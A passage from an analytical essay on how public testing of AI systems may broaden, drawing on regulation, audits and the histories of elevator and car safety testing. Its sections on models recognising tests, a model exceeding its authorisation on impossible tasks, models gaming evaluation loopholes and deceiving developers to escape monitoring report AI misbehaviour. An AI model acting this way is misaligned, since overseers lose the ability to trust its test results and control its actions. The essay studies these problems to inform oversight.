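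The U.S. government also uses voluntary reviews to put pressure on AI developers. An executive order in June told the National Security Agency to develop a secret benchmark of models' hacking abilities. According to Just Security, the agency also sets the threshold above which a model becomes subject to review before release. The order disclaimed any power to create a licensing system.

Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI reportedly got approval for a broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes from these events that the review is "voluntary" in name only.

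The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but the events support much of its case. No statute requires a license, and a company could in principle refuse the review, but one that has just watched the government take a rival's products off the market has a strong reason to accept it. Just Security raises a different concern, that a voluntary system can't bind developers who don't want to take part. Both could be right, because pressure may work on large American companies but not on others.

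Outsiders can't judge the test itself. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the public doesn't even know which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are not independent criticism. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

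One advantage of secrecy is that developers can't train models on questions they haven't seen. The government could hide only the questions, as exam boards do, and still publish the hazards covered, the pass mark and the results.

### Outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a third party's rigorous check of whether a company's safety claims are true, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor would also compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards.

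Most outside assessments of AI systems today use only public information and public products. Developers that do open their records to assessors usually negotiate a separate contract each time. These contracts are seldom public, and they can give the developer a large say over the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers of a favorable report may not be able to tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad finding.

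Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

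The proposed audits would cover four hazards: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Unlike a dresser, which can hurt a child only after it leaves the factory, an AI model with access to a company's computers could do damage before any customer sees it.

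A finding can also go out of date much faster than a crash rating, because developers change their models and the software around them, sometimes within days of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. Automatic monitoring would catch quick changes, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident. This would add something like periodic inspection to what is now mostly an acceptance test.

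The proposal only partly resolves the conflict of interest that arises because the company usually pays the auditor, as toy makers pay their laboratories. The paper recommends standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between companies and auditors, and an official body to audit the auditors. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Many of the paper's writers work for organizations that assess AI, so they know the work well, but their employers would gain from more of it. One works at UL Solutions, a descendant of the laboratory that Merrill founded in 1894.

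Audits are about to become more common. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines that followed in December. Each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

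The promise includes no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep it by signing a contract on December 31 for a narrow audit that takes two years. That would still be a change from having no outside auditor, but how big a change depends on the access the auditors get.

### What is binding

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also evaluate them, deliberately try to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. The developer still runs the evaluation and gives the detailed records to regulators who ask for them, not to the public.

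California's SB 53 also relies on developers to design their own safety practices. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies must disclose the evidence behind those practices and that the state gets powers to check their claims. The reasoning is that officials know too little to write good detailed rules now, and that disclosure will help them write better ones later. This approach is sensible if the state can check the claims, but Ziosi writes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

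New York has a similar law, and Illinois has gone further. Its Senate Bill 315 requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices every year, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). The governor signed it in July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to carry out and publish safety plans. Outsiders can check whether a company follows a published plan, but the company may have promised too little in it.

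Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test or check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | The developer, with records for regulators |
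| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer, with checks by the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July | An independent auditor, every year |
| White House agreement | Voluntary | An auditor that the company hires |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Independent verification organizations, with approval required before release |
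| SAFE AI Act | Proposal | Government evaluators inside the companies |

FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bipartisan bill (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced it, has not signed on to the revised version. SAFE, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would have evaluators test models even before a company used them internally. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. A test that officials design for today's models could be out of date by then.

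### Scores and users' results

Nearly all of these rules concern what a model can do or how its developer behaves. A user-centered test would also measure what happens to the people who use the model.

A randomized study of medical advice shows how large the gap can be between a language model's clinical knowledge and how well people do when they use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of made-up medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

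When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The chatbots alone identified the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%. Users often left out important details, and sometimes they didn't adopt the right condition when the chatbot suggested it.

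Small losses at each step can add up to a gap like this. If a share *d* of users give the necessary details, the model is right for a share *m* of those users, and a share *f* of them follow the advice, the share who end up with the right answer through the chatbot is

*d* × *m* × *f*.

If the model is right 95% of the time and 60% of users succeed at each of the other two steps (an invented figure), the overall success rate is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 34%. In this example, raising the model's accuracy to 100% would increase the total only to 36%, while a chatbot that asked better questions and explained its answers more clearly could help far more people.

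The models in the study, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024. Newer chatbots may be much better at asking for missing details, so the 34.5% is a poor guide to how people would do now. The participants were also only imagining an illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. Still, the study shows that a model can score near-perfectly without benefiting its users, so a developer can't offer the score alone as evidence that its model helps people.

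A good system can also fail to help because people don't use it. Suppose a school buys an AI tutor that answers every question correctly, but only one student in ten ever opens it. A benchmark wouldn't reveal this problem, because the testers ask the questions themselves. For a school deciding whether to buy a tutor, low use matters as much as wrong answers.

### Testing AI in ordinary use

Studies like the medical one are slow, and each covers only a few products in one setting. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose FRAME, a shared system based at Virginia State University, to collect such evidence on a larger scale. They use the term *user entropy* for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool's faults. FRAME would measure this variety, which benchmarks treat as noise to remove.

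In the project's "testing sandbox", large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely for set tasks and describe what they did, including when they gave up. Its "metrics hub" turns these records into regular indicators of how useful a system is, where people struggle with it and how well it handles difficulties. An employer might learn that a writing tool produces good drafts but that staff spend an hour checking each one, which accuracy scores don't measure.

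This would broaden the people and conditions that AI tests represent, but a sandbox still differs from a workplace because panelists know they are taking part in a test and safe tasks have to replace dangerous ones. Organizations that sponsor the evaluations would also help pay for them. FRAME's indicators will themselves need testing to see whether they predict results in real offices and schools.

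Some harms might not appear in any single session. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether an argument proves that others can't be trusted. Each answer may be kind and reasonable, so a tester who marks them one at a time would pass them all, but over many weeks the answers could make the person less willing to consider another view.

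Li and colleagues raise this as a possibility to investigate but have not shown that it is true. Repeated use can also help people, and some studies of AI companions found that users felt less lonely shortly afterward. Someone who is already becoming isolated may turn to a chatbot for that reason, so a link between heavy use and loneliness wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the loneliness. Testing the idea would require choosing a specific harm in advance, then following users and a comparison group over time.

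Incident reports take less work to collect than long studies. California and New York require developers to report "critical safety incidents". FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their definitions of the term with the one in a federal draft. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as a death or an injury, but they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The federal draft doesn't require harm, but it doesn't cover that kind of deception. A narrow definition misses useful warnings. An elevator inspector would want to record an interlock that was tied open even if no one had fallen yet.

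The federal task force on AI has also told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Even complete reports would count harm without showing how much the systems were used, as was true of the early counts of elevator deaths. A company with twice as many incidents as its rival may have ten times as many users, or staff who look harder for incidents.

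### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars come closest to joining the two kinds of testing, because they are AI systems and regulators already know how to count car crashes. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the reports. This reporting requirement also needs enforcement. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

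Existing crash ratings cover a car's body and particular features, such as automatic braking, but give little information about how a self-driving car drives. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) want an outside tester to examine the car's decisions as well. A car whose sensors and brakes work perfectly may still linger in another driver's blind spot, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

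Liu and colleagues' first test, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving exam. The tester puts the car through known situations, such as following another vehicle or having one cut in, at several levels of difficulty, and records whether it crashes. The researchers include ordinary driving partly because a study found that over 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. Unusual situations could still be more dangerous. If they made up only 1% of driving but produced 10% of crashes, they would be about 11 times as dangerous as the rest.

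A driving exam can't show how often a car will crash, and counting crashes on the road takes too long. Suppose human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without killing anyone, and much farther if it killed even one. By then the company would probably have changed the software.

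The second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses simulated traffic to shorten the wait. It makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then corrects for this with a method called *importance sampling*. If a situation *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in real traffic and *Q*(*x*) in the test, a crash in that situation counts as

*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)

crashes. Suppose a sudden cut-in happens on one real trip in 10,000, and the tester makes it happen on one in ten. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. If the car crashes after 50 cut-ins in 1,000 simulated trips, and never otherwise, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or one crash per 20,000 real trips. Finding 50 such crashes without the method would take about a million trips.

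The method gives an accurate crash rate only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulation assumes, the true crash rate in this example is twice the estimate. The simulation might also omit dangers nobody has thought of, although simulated vehicles that interact freely can produce situations nobody scripted.

The tester doesn't need to see the car's software for either test, so an outside organization could run both without negotiating for access as AI auditors must. It would still need the car or a version of its driving system that runs in the simulator. A companion paper applies the method to an open-source driving system. For cars already in service, researchers could check the simulation against NHTSA's crash reports, much as crash ratings were checked against head-on collisions. They would also need the number of miles each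 fleet had driven on similar roads.

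## Whether this history predicts the course of AI evaluation

Self-driving cars fall under an agency that has regulated cars for decades. Most AI systems have no such agency, and people who expect wider testing for them often reason from history. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025), a paper on how people reason with chatbots, puts the idea plainly: the path of large language models "mirrors the history of automobiles". Step by step, the argument is:

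1. AI is becoming part of everyday life, as elevators, cars and household products did.
2. Products that did so in the past drew wider public testing.
3. The causes of that broadening were general, not peculiar to those products.
4. The same causes are present for AI.
5. So public testing of AI will broaden too.

The first premise is well supported. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, although adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

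The second premise has exceptions, including guns and ordinary software. Software is the harder one to dismiss because AI resembles a spreadsheet more than an elevator. Spreadsheets are widely used, yet no agency tests them before they go on sale. Kroll and colleagues point out that developers carefully trace requirements through to the finished software only in highly regulated uses, such as medical devices and flight control. A forecaster who started from software would expect broad testing of AI in a few dangerous uses and little elsewhere.

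The third premise has some support, since similar triggers led testing to broaden for very different products. On the fourth, growth in use, changes in the product and the discovery of gaming are all clearly present for AI, but a good count of harm by cause is missing.

AI testing has already broadened a little, with the European Union's AI Act and Illinois's audit law. It is still uncertain how it will broaden further, and whether the changes will come in time to prevent the harm they address.

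### The case for learning from other products

Weidinger and colleagues argue that testing made other products safer because it tracked real risks, because people kept refining the measurements, and because institutions paid for the work. They cite, for example, heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which reports to a public database helped reveal once the vaccine was in use. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. AI testing had little of this feedback. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for how people interact with it.

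Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on case studies by outside experts in eight fields. Strict testing before sale, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals, often followed well-documented failures. In cybersecurity and banking, tests serve more to reveal risks than to trigger penalties. Microsoft concedes that "no analogy perfectly fits", but sees useful parallels in genome editing and nanoscience, where, as with AI, the risk depends on the use. Microsoft sells AI and would gain from the flexible rules it favors, though that doesn't make the parallel wrong.

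Kroll and colleagues go furthest in denying that AI is exceptional. They cite large technology companies, which keep complex software running while constantly changing it. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and they delay new features if the software exceeds that limit. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. This is good evidence that rapidly changing systems can still be held to a standard. But companies already have a reason to limit downtime, because it costs them money. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that outside pressure is needed where safety conflicts with profit.

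They also argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters beforehand. For instance, some engineers had warned that the space shuttle Challenger's seals might fail in cold weather. If that is typical, AI testers needn't wait for a catastrophe to learn what to test. But the evidence comes from disasters, and investigators rarely count the warnings that weren't followed by one.

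These works mostly argue that AI testing can and should improve, but a need for better tests doesn't guarantee that anyone will provide them, as the parents of children hurt in home elevators discovered.

### Tests that stand in for standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object to comparing AI tests to technical standards, as many defenders of AI testing do. A technical standard is a procedure that experts agree on, usually under a recognized organization. Abdu and Jacobs argue that people in other fields agree on a standard and then test products against it, whereas an AI company can write the test first and present it as though it were the standard. A developer that scores well on its own child safety test can look like an authority on child safety, although no one outside the company has agreed on what "safe" means.

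Abdu and Jacobs apply this criticism to Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for airplanes and cars, and called for more funding for measurement. They read his testimony as a case for delaying regulation and keeping industry experts at the center of it.

Amodei had a point about measurement, but immature measurement is a reason to delay only some tests. The *Chrysler* ruling showed what can happen when an agency requires a test before it has a reliable crash-test dummy. Federal standards for door latches and steering columns, however, took effect years before that dummy was ready.

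Car testing also suggests a partial reply to Abdu and Jacobs. NHTSA and IIHS both published ratings from crash tests that no federal standard yet required. A test can therefore be useful before there is an agreed standard. Neither organization sold cars, though, so their example doesn't address the complaint about companies testing themselves.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), writing before the essay appeared, defend governance through private standards and call its challenges "surmountable". They may be right about standards that several parties negotiate, but Abdu and Jacobs object to evaluations developed without such negotiation.

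Jacobs also co-wrote the paper with Kroll. The two positions are compatible because AI can cause harm in familiar ways while its makers claim an authority that elevator committees had to earn. If lawmakers accept makers' tests as standards, they will feel less pressure to create public ones, and that possibility weakens the forecast.

### Open-ended use

A tester can list most of what people do to a dresser, but people use the same chatbot to write code, ask about a rash and get over a breakup. Weidinger and colleagues note that this range of uses makes it hard to define what a test should measure, and that the same request can produce different answers when repeated.

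Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think the comparison with crash tests fails. Physics gives engineers reason to expect that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h will withstand a slower one, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a chatbot will do with a new request. The researchers made 20 versions of each of 160 dangerous requests, changing only the wording and formatting around the request. They gave every version to 11 models and collected 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one it varied by as much as 20%.

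The models were fairly small, and newer ones may be steadier. The contrast with cars is also overstated. Buyers couldn't tell from physics alone how well the RAV4 would protect a passenger, and researchers had to check crash ratings against deaths on the road. AI testers can similarly check test results against what happens when people use the models.

A product with a perfect test score can still fail many times when many people use it. A model that handles 1,000 randomly chosen requests safely could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million similar requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of the most capable models, also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

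AI has so many uses that a single test of "safe AI" is unlikely. This variety is less of an obstacle to broader testing, because hospitals, schools and courts can each demand tests for their own purposes.

### Products that change after release

A dresser that passes a laboratory test is much the same when it reaches the bedroom. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and by the end of the month had added appendices on two related models and on a group of always-on agents built with Astra. It had also corrected some health scores after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly.

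Such changes give regulators a reason to keep checking. A model that people use over the internet stays on computers the developer controls, so an inspector can retest it, much as an inspector returns to an elevator. A model that anyone can download is more like a dresser, because once people have copies at home, nobody can be sure a repair will reach them all. This strengthens the forecast of in-service checks for models that developers host, but leaves a gap for downloadable ones.

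### Harms that are hard to count

Coroners could count elevator deaths because each one left a body and usually had an obvious cause. Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad. Kroll and colleagues describe a health care algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate how sick they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Discovering this required comparing many patients, because no patient could have seen it from their own case.

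Assigning fault is also difficult. If a hospital's AI assistant recommends the wrong dose, the fault may lie with the model, the company that adapted it, the hospital's records or the nurse who accepted the answer.

AI companies have one advantage over the coroners because conversations leave detailed records. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations people have had with its products. But the company holds those records, so outsiders can't sort the failures by cause.

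This difference weakens the forecast more than any other. Testing could still broaden without a good count, but it would probably expand to cover whatever makes the news.

### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to recognize an emissions test, but AI models can often recognize tests without anyone having intended it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, and that companies' newer models did better than their older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguished tests from real use internally. The ability seems to grow with model size, so it is unlikely to fade.

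A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Testers can't rely on a model to say that it suspects a test, either. Anthropic reported significant test recognition in its Mythos 5 model and said this was "not always verbalized".

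Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of some kind of real situation, recognizes 60% of the tests and always behaves well in those. The tests will show a rate of

0.4 × 5% = 2%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to discard runs in which the model seems to have noticed the test. In this example, that would restore the true 5% only if the testers caught every case and the remaining runs were typical of real use.

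This problem makes a good test result less reassuring and could leave a danger undetected until the model is in use. It also gives testers another reason to study models in service, so it doesn't make testing less likely to broaden.

### Speed of change

An AI developer that released a major model every four months would release nine in the three years between Euro NCAP revisions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than the company could maintain its formal testing procedures, and that Claude itself was doing much of the evaluating.

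Developers can also write a new AI test much faster than a laboratory can design a new crash dummy. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI wrote a test of whether a model would exceed its authorization when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the previous model did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. The improvement may be real, but OpenAI both wrote the test and trained the model.

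The speed of AI development is therefore a bigger obstacle for laws than for tests. It casts more doubt on whether public requirements will arrive in time than on whether they will arrive at all. Models also quickly become too capable for old tests, so someone has to write new ones.

### Harms too large to learn from

People could change the safety code after an elevator accident, but that would not be possible if an AI system killed most people or permanently escaped human control. Researchers disagree about how likely such outcomes are. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on hypothetical future systems, which they think draws attention away from people AI is harming now.

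Their concern about attention is reasonable, but the argument from history still fails for harms of this size. Elevators, cars and dressers injured people one or a few at a time, so their history can't show that learning from accidents works when the first accident is too large.

Some industries have accepted oversight before their worst accidents. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aviation leaders supported because they thought flying couldn't reach its commercial potential without federal safety rules. Even in aviation, much stricter rules came only after high-profile accidents such as the 1956 Grand Canyon crash. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal, based on a principle from nuclear regulation, to require developers to show that certain risks are below a set threshold. The possibility of catastrophe does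 little to weaken the forecast that AI testing will broaden, but it is the best reason to doubt that testing would broaden soon enough at the usual pace.

### Six predictions

The predictions below run to the end of 2029, and their percentages are rough judgments. "Required" means required by US federal, US state or European Union law.

| Subject | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
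|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Someone other than the developer decides the content of a required test for frontier models | 70% | Developers still choose the content of every required test |
| Hazards | A required test adds a hazard after a publicized incident | 80% | No hazard is added, or none follows an incident |
| Left-out users | Required chatbot tests cover children before they cover speakers of less common languages | 65% | Neither group is covered, or languages come first |
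| Ratings | No American or EU agency publishes graded safety results for named consumer chatbots | 65% | One agency does |
| In-service checks | An outside party must retest frontier models after release | 65% | Required outside tests still end at release |
| Gaming | Researchers show that a model did well on an official safety test and much worse in use because of the test's conditions | 90% | Researchers with good access look and find no such case |

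If the six predictions were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 14%. They aren't quite independent, since a law that gave outsiders control of a test might also require them to repeat it.

**Authorship.** Officials want to know about dangers that developers have a commercial reason to play down. They will still need the developers' knowledge, so company engineers will probably help draft the tests, as elevator engineers did. The new audit rules and the bills in Congress suggest the same. However, Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, sees policymakers in several major jurisdictions shifting their emphasis from harm toward productivity and innovation. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* adds that regulators often struggle to challenge developers' self-assessments because the technical and legal vocabularies don't match.

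**Hazards.** An incident gives officials a reason to adopt a test that somebody has already prepared. OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face incident is an example of the first step, a developer's response. The prediction is that a public requirement will follow at least once.

**Left-out users**

Parents and children's groups are well placed to campaign in the countries that write most of the rules. OpenAI already runs separate tests for users under 18, covering subjects such as self-harm and emotional reliance. Speakers of less common languages are scattered and have less influence, although models work less well for them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people from poorer regions are seldom included in evaluations, as evaluators or as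 subjects. Such gaps can last a long time. Kroll and colleagues note that most pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, are far less accurate on darker skin, yet the FDA did not issue a formal alert until 2021.

**Ratings.** An agency could subscribe to a chatbot and test it without asking the developer, much as NHTSA buys the cars it tests. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* reports a suggestion that NIST, which has run neutral public tests of facial recognition, could do similar work on legal AI. The obstacle is more political than technical, since the administration stopped the American testing center from publishing its assessments of models. A new administration could quickly reverse that decision, so this prediction is one of the easier ones to overturn.

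AI models change often while in service, so a single test is hard to defend. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that governance should rest on ongoing evaluation. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use it with tools. Illinois's audits examine the developer's safety practices but don't retest the model. Lawmakers might decide that such monitoring and audits together are enough.

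**Gaming.** Developers have strong reasons to do well on any official test, and models can now add to the gaming by recognizing when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. The main uncertainty is whether researchers will have enough access to compare a model's test results with its behavior in use.

### What ought to happen

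Some of these outcomes are likely but not desirable. Testing for harms to children first would reflect who can organize, which may not match who suffers most. If evaluators start testing for a hazard only after it causes an incident, they are too late to prevent that incident.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with high-risk uses such as medicine and law, or with the most vulnerable people. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to agree on standards before adopting evaluations, and to involve the public, experts in each kind of harm and people affected by AI. This advice could be right even if no government follows it, though Abdu and Jacobs don't expect it to settle political disagreements about what AI is for.

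Few people have asked whether a test of an AI should include the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues want mandatory human oversight of high-risk systems, along with audits of their real outputs. Kroll and colleagues warn that people who only watch a machine lose concentration. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a bicyclist it had failed to recognize, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. If both groups are right, regulators shouldn't accept human oversight as a safeguard until someone has tested whether the overseers notice errors. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) examined 11 current benchmarks and found none that tested even whether an answer helps the user check it.

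Timing is a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Microsoft's experts and the campaigners against the 5-inch gap in home elevators also found early design choices difficult to undo.

That is a reason to give early AI tests an expiry date, but not to put off all testing. Officials could also require developers to keep records of serious failures by cause, and give independent researchers access to them. Those records would be useful whichever tests turned out to be best, and they would be hard to reconstruct ten years later.
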